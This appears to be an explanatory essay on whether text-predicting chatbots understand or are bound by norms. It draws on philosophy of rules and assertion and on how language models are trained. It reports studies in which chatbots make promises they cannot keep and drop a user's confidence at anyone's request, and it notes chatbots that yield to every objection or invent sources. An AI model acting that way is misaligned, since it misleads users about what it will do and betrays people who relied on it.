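# Whether chatbots trained to predict text can understand or be bound by norms

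## Norms, habits and how a chatbot chooses its words

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Companies train these networks on very large collections of human writing, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The output mostly reads like the writing of a competent, polite person. The grammar is right, the tone suits the occasion, and claims usually come with reasons.

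Grammar, politeness, honesty and sound argument all depend on norms, which are standards for how something ought to be done. People learn norms from one another and correct those who fall short. A chatbot learns to write from text that people wrote. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether it can understand norms and be bound by them, or whether it only reproduces patterns in the writing of people who follow them. To follow the disagreement, a newcomer needs to know a little about both the philosophy of norms and how text prediction works.

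### Norms and regularities

A regularity is a pattern in what happens. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, uses two regularities to explain an idea of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Most people walk across the street rather than skip, and most people cross at a crosswalk. Skipping across is merely uncommon, but onlookers may think that crossing in the middle of the block is improper or forbidden. Hart called the purely predictive attitude towards such patterns the external point of view and the evaluative attitude the internal point of view. On his "practice theory", a group has a social rule requiring some behaviour if enough members regularly behave that way and enough of them take the internal point of view towards the pattern, treating it as a reason to act and as grounds for criticising those who depart from it. The criticism need not be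 moral. For example, someone can think that passing the port to the right violates the rule without seeing any moral reason to pass it to the left.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that driving on the right in the United States is a convention, while eating and sleeping, which everyone does, are not. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as solutions to recurring coordination problems. Each driver prefers to keep right as long as the others do, and keeping left would have worked as well. Lewis's analysis doesn't refer to what anyone ought to do, but he thought conventions would tend to become norms anyway, because people who know that others expect and want them to conform have a reason to do so, and others will reproach them if they don't. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could in theory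 keep up a Lewis convention without ever regarding it as a norm or enforcing it.

Gilbert also pointed out that a norm can survive after most people stop following it. A circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party even though few of them still send any. Counting what people do therefore cannot settle whether a norm exists, since people can also behave regularly without a norm. This is a problem for anything that learns from a record of human behaviour, though a smaller one than it first appears, because the record may also include people telling each other that they ought to send a note.

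Hart's account has a well-known difficulty. In baseball, a batter is out after three strikes, and fielders move closer to home when a weak player is at bat. Players and fans approve of people who follow either practice and disapprove of those who don't, yet only the first looks like a rule. G. J. Warnock raised the problem in 1971 with an example from cricket, and most philosophers who discuss it think it refutes Hart. Kaplan disagrees, and reports an earlier reply by Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, who hold that there is a rule about moving closer, but that it is unwritten and not one of the rules of baseball. Their reply seems the natural one if "norm" is to cover grammar and argument as well as law, because a fielder who stays back has made a mistake even though he has broken no regulation.

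*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gives a more recent definition that leaves out attitudes. Behaviour is normative, on this definition, when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A sanction is any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, even a raised eyebrow. This differs from Hart's account, in which a norm consists partly in how people regard a pattern of behaviour. The difference matters for machines because a pattern of sanctioning is itself a regularity and leaves traces in text.

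### Four relations to a norm

People and machines can relate to the same norm in several ways, and failing to distinguish these causes much confusion. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has applied for a job with her employer's competitor and asks it to keep this secret. The chatbot answers, "I promise."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, classed promising as a commissive, an utterance by which a speaker undertakes to do something. David Hume had earlier described a promise as a form of words with which a speaker expresses a resolution and accepts a penalty for failing to carry it out. Philosophers have long disputed where a promise gets its force, and the encyclopedia's entry on promises traces that dispute from the ancients onwards. A rough statement of the norm is enough for this example: whoever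 promises to keep a secret ought not to reveal it unless the person who confided it gives permission.

A chatbot conforms to a norm against revealing a secret if it does not reveal the secret, for whatever reason or cause. If the secret is a job application, the chatbot conforms even if it only stays silent because it stores nothing after the conversation closes and nobody asks about the application. A locked drawer can conform in the same way. Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, since someone who does A conforms to every rule of the form "do A if C" in which C is true. Conformity therefore reveals very little about which rule, if any, helped produce the behaviour.

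Chatbots sometimes make promises that they cannot even conform to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises of a later action that nothing in the chatbot's tools or surrounding software could carry out, such as a promise to follow up made by a system that cannot start a conversation. Unlike a broken promise, an empty commitment is already certain to fail when it is made, because of how the system is configured. The study tested models on 293 follow-up requests in five set-ups, each adding one more means of making something last beyond the current turn. When models had no such means and were not told what they could do, four smaller open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses, and a frontier model failed in 4.4%. The frontier model kept its rate low by deferring and asking, not by using the tools it had, and every model still made some promises without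 the tool call needed to carry them out. Our user's secret is a slightly different case, since she asked for silence and not for an action. Still, if the company that runs the chatbot keeps logs that its staff can read, "I promise" covers something the chatbot cannot control.

Understanding the norm takes more than conforming to it. At a minimum it involves three abilities:

- Recognising new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) begins with someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and is following the rule "add 2". Going on with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule and going on with 13, 19, 20 does not, whether or not anybody has got that far before. The secret has its own unwritten continuations. A colleague may ask whether the user seems happy in her job, or a manager may ask for a summary of the week's conversations, and neither request mentions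 a job application.
- Telling a breach from an oddity. A reply to the manager in rhyming couplets would be very strange, and would break no promise. A dull, perfectly ordinary summary that mentions the interview would.
- Giving the norm as a reason. To "Why won't you tell me?" the fitting answer is that someone confided this and has a claim to silence. A report that such questions usually receive no answer would miss the point.

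The last two abilities follow Hart's contrast between predicting and evaluating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) similarly says that once a person adopts a norm, it guides her behaviour, she judges behaviour by it, and she often becomes motivated to enforce it on others. The computational linguist David Schlangen uses the term "norm participation" for taking part in the whole exchange of offering, demanding, challenging and revising such reasons.

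Setting the third requirement too high would be a mistake. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people cannot put into a standard formula even though they agree on the instances. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. A person who understands that norm may only be able to say "you're too close". It is also not clear that understanding a norm requires a sentence-like rule stored in the head. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several other arrangements, and Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews suggest that some norms are not represented in individual minds at all but emerge from repeated interaction. The three abilities concern what a person or system can do and don't specify the internal process behind it.

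Responding to a norm takes more than understanding it. A confidence trickster can understand promises perfectly and still not be moved to keep them. A norm-responsive system does what the norm requires because the norm requires it, and adjusts when the norm or its application changes. In the example, the user might write a week later that she has told her manager everything and the chatbot may speak freely. The chatbot had to stay silent until then, but no longer does. If the manager writes instead that the promise is off, the chatbot must still stay silent, because it did not make the promise to him.

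*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed language models in a simulated workplace chat and varied who tried to cancel a promise. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning first, dropped promises when anyone directly cancelled them. Once a promise had lapsed, nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who declared it back in force. A system that lets anyone cancel a promise is following the latest instruction rather than the norm of promising. Adding the rule about who may release whom to the models' input stopped the undue deference, which could be read as a first response to the norm or as obedience to one more instruction. The workplace was synthetic, English-only and scripted, and most runs used a single sample, so the overall pattern is suggestive, but the results for any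 one model are less reliable.

Finally, a person can be bound by a norm, meaning that she is answerable to it and others may rightly criticise, correct or sanction her for a breach. She can be bound without standing in the other relations to the norm. Someone who has forgotten a promise is still bound by it, and so is someone who never meant to keep it. Austin called the second kind of promise insincere and counted it as an abuse. If the secret gets out, our user will feel let down, but it is unclear whom she may reproach. Perhaps the words "I promise" bound nobody. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, raises the same doubt about whether an emailed promise that a language model may have written promises the recipient anything. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, holds that responsibility for a chatbot's speech acts seems best attributed to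 the chatbot itself. This leads to a dilemma, since either such machines do not really speak or the notion of responsibility has to become broader.

### How the words "I promise" come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software first cuts a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more, and replaces each token with a number. The network takes the sequence so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

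In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network works through a vast body of text and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. The text itself supplies the right answer, namely the token that in fact came next. The measure of error is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, p(x_t | x_1…x_(t−1)) is the probability the network gave to that token given all the tokens before it, and Σ sums over the positions. A position adds nothing to the loss if the network gave the actual token a probability of 1, about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident errors raise the loss a lot. For example, if the network gave the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, they add 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, for a total loss of 2.30. That is also the negative logarithm of 0.1, the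 product of the three probabilities. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability that the model assigns to whole texts as people wrote them. The training program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, would alter the loss, changes them all a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

The training formula has no term for truth or propriety. The training text includes kept promises, broken promises and the reproaches that followed, and the formula counts a token from any of them in the same way.

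To produce text, the model runs the same computation with no right answer supplied. Call the score of token i z_i. Its probability is then

p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T)

where the sign ∝ means that one divides each value by the total so that all the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Here is an invented example. The user has asked for secrecy, the reply so far consists of the word "I", and only three tokens are in the running: "promise" with a score of 3, "will" with 2 and "cannot" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which total 28.47, and dividing by the total gives about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. At T = 0.5 the scores double before exponentiation, and the leading token pulls further ahead.

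| Candidate token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promise | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| will | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| cannot | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

The program then samples, meaning it draws one token at random with these probabilities. At T = 1, the reply would continue with "promise" in about seven runs out of ten. In roughly one run in 28, the same model, given the same request, would produce "cannot" and begin a refusal. At T = 0.5, it would produce "cannot" about once in 460 runs, and as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

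After the program draws a token, it adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. Once the text contains "I promise", those words influence the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that follow. The promise can affect later output only in this way, unless other software saves it. When a new conversation begins with an empty text, a bare language model has no trace of the user's secret or of its own reply.

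A freshly pretrained model does not yet behave like a chatbot. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Post-training changes this. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good replies, with the same loss as before. They then have the model write several replies to one request, let people or another model judge which is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. Where a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass its tests, an automatic check can replace the judge. If the judges favoured replies that were frank about what a chatbot can keep private, the score of "promise" in the example would fall. The model still produces text by the same steps of scoring, conversion and sampling, but the scores now reflect more than what people wrote, which affects whether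 it is accurate to say that a chatbot "only" predicts text. Finally, developers add hidden instructions, markers that separate the user's turns from the chatbot's, and often a memory or other tools.

### From prediction to norms

*beyond bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, draws a conclusion about norms from this account of the mechanism. Its subject is closely related to promises. Chatbots routinely produce sentences in the form of an apology, and the paper holds that they do so simply because they echo the kinds of things people say. It gives further reasons for denying that these are real apologies, based on the linguistic and moral agency that an apology requires, but many people find the argument about echoing convincing on its own.

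In the case of the secret, the argument is that the chatbot sampled the words "I promise" using probabilities it learned from which tokens follow which in human writing. Those probabilities describe regularities in what is likely, whereas a norm concerns what ought to happen. Philosophers have long drawn a similar contrast about people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following explains, facts about a speaker's dispositions seem to be facts about what she would say, and Saul Kripke objected that what she means by a word bears on what she ought to say. On this argument, if a chatbot's output depends only on likelihoods, then the norm of keeping promises has no part in producing it, even when the chatbot keeps the secret. The inference at issue is from "it only predicts likely text" to "it cannot respond to norms".

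## The view that chatbots match norms without taking part in them

According to the argument from prediction, a description of how a chatbot works wouldn't mention norms, but a description of the neurons in a speaker's brain wouldn't mention them either. A stronger argument is that language use is a social practice in which people are accountable to one another for what they say. On this view, a machine might produce every sentence that a competent speaker would and still not be taking part, just as someone who copies out the moves of a chess game isn't playing one.

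### Assertion and the space of reasons

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. Nobody asks a thermometer how it knows the temperature, even if it is accurate to a tenth of a degree. But a person who says it is 30 degrees outside can expect that question, and if she has no answer, she was not entitled to make the claim. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen 2022) draws on Sellars's passage, among other sources.

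Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of meaning. In his account, someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment and claims to be entitled to it. According to the summary in *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), understanding an assertion means tracking what follows from it and assessing whether the speaker is entitled to it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last train has gone. She is now committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that Ben can't get home by rail tonight. She can't consistently add that there is a train at 11.40. Ben may ask how she knows. If she says that she read the timetable, she has supported her entitlement to the claim. If Ben then notices that she read the Sunday timetable on a Saturday, she loses that entitlement and ought to take the claim back. If he hadn't noticed, he could have passed the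 news on and pointed to Ana when challenged. Throughout, each of them keeps score of what both have committed themselves to and what both are entitled to say.

Brandom contrasts such speakers with a parrot that squawks "red" when it sees a red thing. The parrot may do this as reliably as any person, but it doesn't know that whatever is red is coloured, that a thing red all over isn't green, or that poor light would be a reason to look again. Brandom concludes that the parrot has not claimed that anything is red, because its squawk commits it to nothing.

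Chatbots differ from the parrot, which responds to red things but cannot make the relevant inferences. A language model trained only on text has had no contact with red things, but it readily produces those inferences. If Brandom required only inferential skill, chatbots would do much better than parrots. But he also requires the speaker to undertake a commitment that others can hold her to, and most of the disagreement about chatbots concerns what undertaking such a commitment requires.

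### Schlangen's tiger

Schlangen brought these ideas to language technology with a short example. A speaker looks past a friend's shoulder and says "There is a tiger." An overhearer can explain the remark by reasoning that she said it because she believes there is a tiger, and that she believes this because there is one. The explanation has to include her belief because she may be wrong, and the animal may only be Tibby, an oversized tabby cat.

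Each link in the chain has the form "if C, then you ___ A", where C is a condition and A is an action or the forming of a belief. Schlangen asks what belongs in the blank. Leaving it empty would make the claim too strong, since people who see tigers don't automatically report them. "Normally" would describe only a regularity. His answer is "ought to":

- If certain visual features confront you, you ought to believe that there is a tiger.
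- If you believe that, you ought to believe that there is a mammal, a four-legged animal and a living thing.
- If you believe it and want to tell someone in English, you ought to say "there is a tiger".

The links also run backwards. Someone who says the words is committed to the conditions being met, and invites correction if they aren't.

An image-captioning system learns from pictures paired with captions. It turns visual features directly into a sentence, without forming a belief that anyone could ask about. To the extent that its captions match the reference captions, it conforms to the norm for describing pictures. Schlangen calls this norm conformance and distinguishes it from norm participation, in which people offer, request and challenge norms as reasons.

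A listener can challenge someone who calls an animal a tiger in two ways. He can dispute whether the condition holds, by pointing out that the animal has spots and tigers have stripes. Or he can ask "Says who?" and dispute whether there is any such norm, or whether he should accept its authority. Disputes about authority can reach the courts. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court held that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. Examining tomatoes more closely would not have settled the case. Most corrections are more ordinary. Schlangen cites a 1986 study in which about half of the attempts at communication by children between twelve and eighteen months led to some repair, the linguists' word for fixing trouble in a conversation. A later study across several languages found an attempt at repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

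Schlangen rejects the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, which would make its conformance indistinguishable from participation. According to Schlangen, this assumes that there is a single set of correct norms and that the training data already contain it. Whether a dandelion is a weed, for example, depends on whose garden it grows in and what the gardener wants, and people can argue about it. A system that agrees perfectly with an answer key has matched one way of settling such arguments but cannot reopen them.

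The reply works well against a captioning system, which only turns pictures into captions. It is weaker against a chatbot, because its training text contains the arguments about weeds as well as the labels.

Schlangen also concludes that the organisation that deploys a captioning system has to answer for the system's "commitments". Someone who objects to a caption needs someone to answer the objection, and the system cannot do so because it cannot "suffer the consequences". He has a similar worry about language models as sources of information. A search engine lists pages that each have a reputation, and a reader can inherit entitlement from them, as Ben did from Ana. A language model that composes the answer itself breaks this link and does not replace it. Many chatbots now cite web pages, which restores part of the link when the cited page supports the sentence.

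### Form, images and reference

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. Training text contains only the expressions, so in their view it gives a system no way to learn which intents they are paired with.

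They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies, without ever having seen the things that A and B discuss. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A talked about ropes and nails, and A is satisfied because she reads meaning into the reply. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has, the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

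Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such requests far better. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. It counts less against their claim about meaning, which concerns what the system has learned rather than how long it can appear to understand. But their argument covers only systems trained only to predict strings, so as it stands it doesn't apply to today's chatbots, which have also gone through post-training, often with images.

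Schlangen thinks that images would give a model some contact with the visible world but leave the main gap open. He starts from an exchange with GPT-3, which called green "refreshing and vibrant" and repeated itself when asked which of two objects in front of the screen was green. He grants that the test is unfair to a model with no camera, and a camera would fix that failure. But a captioning system has pictures and still only conforms to norms. Pictures add links from the world to words, while speakers must also correctly link words to other words and to actions. In every case there is something they ought to do, which someone else may dispute. Learning from a new type of data in the same way as before gives a model more regularities to match.

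Text predictors may need images less than the octopus story implies. Language models and vision models both represent things as long lists of numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that a simple linear transformation brings the representations of a text-trained model close to those of a separately trained vision model, and concludes that statistical regularities in text can encode an implicit grounding. The evidence suggests that text preserves a good deal of the world's structure. But the researcher who fits the transformation has access to both sets of representations, while the octopus has only one. The match also doesn't bear on whether anyone can ask the system on whose authority it makes a claim.

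Steffen Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* replies to the octopus in another way, using Saul Kripke's theory of names. Suppose Martha has had no access to news for many years, and the first thing she ever hears about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's claim that he was not born in the United States. When she repeats it, she is talking about Obama, although she knows nothing true about him and couldn't pick him out in a crowd. A chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the people who first gave it to him. So a word can refer even when its user, like the octopus, cannot identify what it refers to.

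Kripke adds the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not continue the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, so the condition seems to exclude them, and another philosopher, Mallory, had already raised this objection. Koch answers that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses continuous with earlier ones. In a language model, training does this instead, because it builds the model to use words as the training text uses them. His claim is about what the words refer to, not about whether the model refers to anything by using them.

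Koch's answer is persuasive for well-known names, though it provides no chain for the people and publications that chatbots sometimes invent. It also barely weakens the social view. If "Obama" in a chatbot's reply refers to Obama, it does so because people named him and went on talking about him. The reply can then be true or false, and readers can check it, but it remains open whether anyone has asserted it. Defenders of mere conformance can therefore drop the claim that chatbot text is meaningless, and their position is stronger without it.

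### Asymmetric communication and discourse ethics

Fenoglio defends a version of this view. He accepts that chatbots take part in communication as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined it, where communication is complete when a receiver interprets an utterance, whatever went on inside the sender. Elena Esposito extended Luhmann's idea to algorithms. But Fenoglio argues that a chatbot's output has no standing of its own as right, justified or binding. He calls this kind of exchange asymmetric communication and defines it by three conditions: only the human receiver enforces correctness, only human beings bear the commitments and the accountability, and the practical standing of an output depends entirely on what people do with it. An answer that nobody reads has no standing, and an answer that a reader rejects counts only as a move that she has assessed and rejected.

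Fenoglio holds that these conditions stay the same however capable the model becomes, though they are easier to forget with better models. He applies them to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's fluent falsehoods. The word suggests a mind that has perceived or believed something wrongly. On his account, the reader has instead applied a standard of entitlement to a text that carried no entitlement.

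Fenoglio takes the same view of conventions that language models settle on by interacting with one another. He says these are stable patterns, and that whether they count as norms depends on whether people later take them up. This is harder to accept. If a population of programs corrected one another's departures from a convention for years with no human watching, they could already have a norm as Leibo and colleagues define it, which is a widely shared pattern of sanctioning. Fenoglio denies this because no human has assessed the exchange, which comes close to assuming that only human assessment can count.

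The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers another way to describe what a chatbot lacks. In his theory, anyone who speaks sincerely in order to reach an understanding makes three claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she means it. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, explains that these claims rest, respectively, on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to other people and to her inner life. Together these relations make up a "lifeworld" that speakers share. Even a liar depends on it, since a lie works only if listeners expect the three claims to hold.

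Monti argues that chatbots have none of these relations. Their claims to truth derive from claims that people made in the training text. They are not peers among people, a position from which they could judge what is appropriate, and, he says, they have no inner states that a claim of sincerity could express. He calls them "linguistic machines", which produce a communicative performance without full communicative competence. A chatbot that could show which training sources lay behind a statement would come closer to the give and take of human conversation, but Monti thinks it would still fall short because it would be reporting on other people's contact with the world.

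His second argument concerns reflection. People who reach an understanding can question and change the norms under which they are talking. A chatbot may correct a mistake or alter its tone when a user objects, but its developers set its guidelines from outside. If they ban certain words, Monti writes, the chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it.

Monti assumes that chatbots have no inner states and does not show it. The example of the banned words also fails to separate criticizing a rule from getting it changed. A chatbot can contest a ban in the sense that it can produce a good criticism of it if a user asks, but it normally cannot get the ban changed. Many human employees are in much the same position with their employer's style guide. They can, however, complain to a manager, persuade colleagues or resign, and they can press their objection whether or not anyone has asked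 for it. Monti's argument needs this difference in what speakers can do with an objection, since chatbots and employees can both voice one.

### When chatbots give reasons

Schlangen compared human speakers with captioning systems and with the GPT-3 of 2022. Current chatbots are harder to classify. Suppose a user uploads a photograph, and the chatbot says that it shows a tiger and was probably taken in India. Asked why it thinks the animal is a tiger, the chatbot mentions the stripes. When the user replies that the marks are spots, it looks again, agrees that the animal is a leopard, and withdraws its remark about India. If the user asks who decides what counts as a leopard, it can explain how zoologists classify cats and where they disagree. The chatbot has offered reasons, answered a request for them and changed its answer when challenged, as Schlangen's definition of participation requires.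 He wrote in 2022 that a system which kept up a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and reacted to corrections "would go some way" towards more meaningful language use.

A defender who still sees only conformance must therefore ask for more, most obviously that the reasons a chatbot gives influence what it claims. A chatbot produces its explanation by the same steps of scoring and sampling as the original claim, and it may say "because of the stripes" simply as the usual thing to say about tigers, even if the stripes had no influence on the word "tiger". Retractions raise the same doubt. A system that backs down whenever a user objects has learned what commonly follows an objection, whereas a speaker who treats her claim as answerable to reasons backs down only when the objection is good, and then also gives up whatever depended on the claim. In the simulated workplace chat, the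 models that let anyone cancel a promise did not meet this standard.

The requirement is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for the defender. Schlangen says that he is not describing the process by which people produce or interpret speech. For him, it is enough that speakers can give beliefs and intentions as reasons afterwards. People also often invent their reasons after the event, and nobody concludes that they have stopped taking part in the practice. Demanding that a chatbot's stated reasons be the ones that led to what it said therefore holds it to a stricter standard than Schlangen sets for people. Testing how it responds to good and bad objections avoids this unfairness, but experiments can then settle the matter, and the answer may differ from one model to the next. The defender could then no longer argue that chatbots merely conform to norms because of what they are.

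One could also require that commitments last. Once Ana has learned that she misread the timetable, she ought to tell the next person something different, and Ben could reproach her if she didn't. A chatbot that concedes to one user that the animal is a leopard will probably call it a tiger for the next, because the conversation doesn't change the network's weights. Koch notes a similar limit on names that a user introduces in a chat, which keep their borrowed reference only within that chat. This makes a chatbot a poor partner for scorekeeping across conversations, but the gap depends on how companies build their products. A memory that carried corrections forward, or regular retraining on them, would narrow it.

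Fenoglio's criterion for undertaking a commitment is "not behavioral but positional". A speaker must have a place in a practice of mutual assessment, in which others can challenge and sanction what the speaker does, and the speaker bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlement. No behaviour can satisfy this criterion, and Fenoglio says he designed it that way. He considers experiments in which models reported some of their own internal states, and replies that even reliable self-reports would show only causal connections. On his view, the exchange about the leopard therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has undertaken a commitment, however well it argues.

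Brandom's theory can also lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest that chatbots already belong to a practice of assessment because of the way developers train them. When people judge pairs of replies in post-training, a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It does so by reducing the average of

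−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred reply, r_l is the score of the rejected one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the preferred reply is one point ahead, the loss is about 0.31, and if it is one point behind, about 1.31. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a form of what Brandom calls sanctioning, and conclude that what counts as correct arises within a practice that people and chatbots share.

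If feedback were enough to make a system a participant, the parrot would have been one too, since its trainer presumably withheld a nut whenever it said "red" to something green. Brandom's contrast would then fail. A rater who prefers one reply to another need not say why, and the model has no chance to ask or object. Feedback of this kind can explain how a system came to conform, but something more would have to happen for the system to take part in the assessment. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models are rational users of concepts in Brandom's sense.

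Yet Fenoglio's criterion concerns who is bound by a norm, which does not settle who understands it. A person can be bound by a promise without understanding it, and may also understand a norm without being bound by it. A disbarred lawyer has lost her standing to address the court, but she still understands the rules of evidence and can see when a barrister has broken one. Fenoglio would answer that understanding is itself a status within a practice, and that the lawyer acquired hers while she belonged to one. But to get from a chatbot's lack of standing to a lack of understanding, a defender would have to show that nobody can come to understand a norm without first having been answerable under it, and the positional criterion presupposes this. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position of the required kind, and rules out only that they could earn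 it by capability alone. Infants, after all, are corrected as speakers long before they can justify a word.

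## The view that learned patterns can amount to following norms

A child whose parents correct her for calling a fox a dog can, a few years later, explain why the animal is a fox and correct other people. If training can take a child from merely conforming to norms to following them, it might do the same for a machine. Sellars developed a careful version of this idea, and his "space of reasons" also underlies the opposing view.

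### Pattern-governed behaviour

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) describes what he calls pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because responses that fitted it were reinforced and those that didn't were extinguished, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. Natural selection produced bees' signalling in this way, and parents deliberately train their children in a similar way.

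Parents reason, roughly, that a child ought to say "red" when she sees red things, so they ought to encourage some of her responses and discourage others. Sellars calls the first an ought-to-be, a norm for how things should be. A clock ought to strike on the hour in the same sense, and it can fall short of this without having acted. The second is an ought-to-do, a norm for how someone should act. The child can satisfy the ought-to-be without knowing about it, but her parents must understand the ought-to-do to obey it.

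The child's "This is red" is therefore more than a habit, but she isn't deliberately obeying a rule, because she doesn't decide to say it. Sellars compares it to feeling sorrow for someone who is bereaved, which is not an action either but can still be correct or incorrect. Yet the rule for "red" helps to explain why she says it, because her parents had the rule in mind when they trained her. This answers the claim that norms play no part in producing a chatbot's words if those words depend only on learned likelihoods, since a norm can shape behaviour through the people who did the training.

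Sellars thinks that every language needs three types of pattern-governed behaviour:

- Language entry. The speaker responds to things around her with suitable words, such as "This table is red".
- Moves within language. She goes from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men", and she avoids saying "It is raining and it is not raining". Sellars thinks that avoiding bad combinations matters far more than producing good ones.
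- Language departure. She says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it.

Her utterances have meaning once they work in these ways, even if she has never thought about a rule. Sellars compares two men to show that a person can make an inference without thinking about rules. Jones says that all men are mortal and immediately says that no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that if he is entitled to make the first statement, he is entitled to make the second, and then he makes both. According to Sellars, only Jones has inferred one statement from the other, while Smith has reasoned about what he may say.

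To criticise as well as conform, the child must also learn to respond to words themselves. She learns to classify sentences as she classifies tables, to reason about what she says, and to correct herself and other speakers. Eventually she can propose new standards. Sellars counts her as a full member of the linguistic community only at this stage, though he denies that the stage is simply added on top of earlier ones, since children grope towards all of these abilities at once. Criticism is an action, so she now has ought-to-do rules to obey too. But on his account, criticism rests on more trained responses of the same general sort, applied to language instead of tables.

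Post-training fits this picture well. Raters prefer an honest reply because they, or the company that instructs them, think replies ought to be honest, so a norm of honesty helps to explain what the chatbot later says. Pretraining fits less well, because the standard at each position is just the token the writer used. Chatbots make many of the right moves within language, and they comment on sentences as readily as on anything else. They are less reliable at language departure, the move from words to action. For example, they promise to follow up and then don't.

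Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the moves and transitions on which he bases his account of meaning. This matters because whether a chatbot makes the same moves as a person depends on how precisely one describes them. For example, "withdraws a claim when someone objects" fits both, but adding "with good reason" may make the description fit only the person.

Another difficulty is that Sellars's account requires a trainer who grasps a rule and obeys it, and the trainee's behaviour seems to get its correctness from the trainer. One could accept this account and still say that the norms of a chatbot's speech belong to the people who trained it. Having another model judge the replies doesn't help, since one can then ask whether that model grasps the rule or also merely conforms to it. A view on which learned patterns are enough for following norms would have to explain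 the trainers' grasp of rules in terms of patterns too.

### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues (2024), who define norms by patterns of sanctioning, treat humans and AIs alike. A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), develops their account of humans. They suppose that each adult has something like a language model in her brain, which her culture has already trained, and that she acts by completing patterns. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues say they don't claim to describe what people "really are" and want readers to judge the model by its usefulness.

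The basic step resembles the production of a chatbot's next token:

a ~ p(· | φ(z))

Here z is everything currently in the person's "global workspace", which holds what she observes, remembers and thinks. The function φ turns this into a prompt, p is the trained network, and ~ means the action a is a sample from the network's probabilities.

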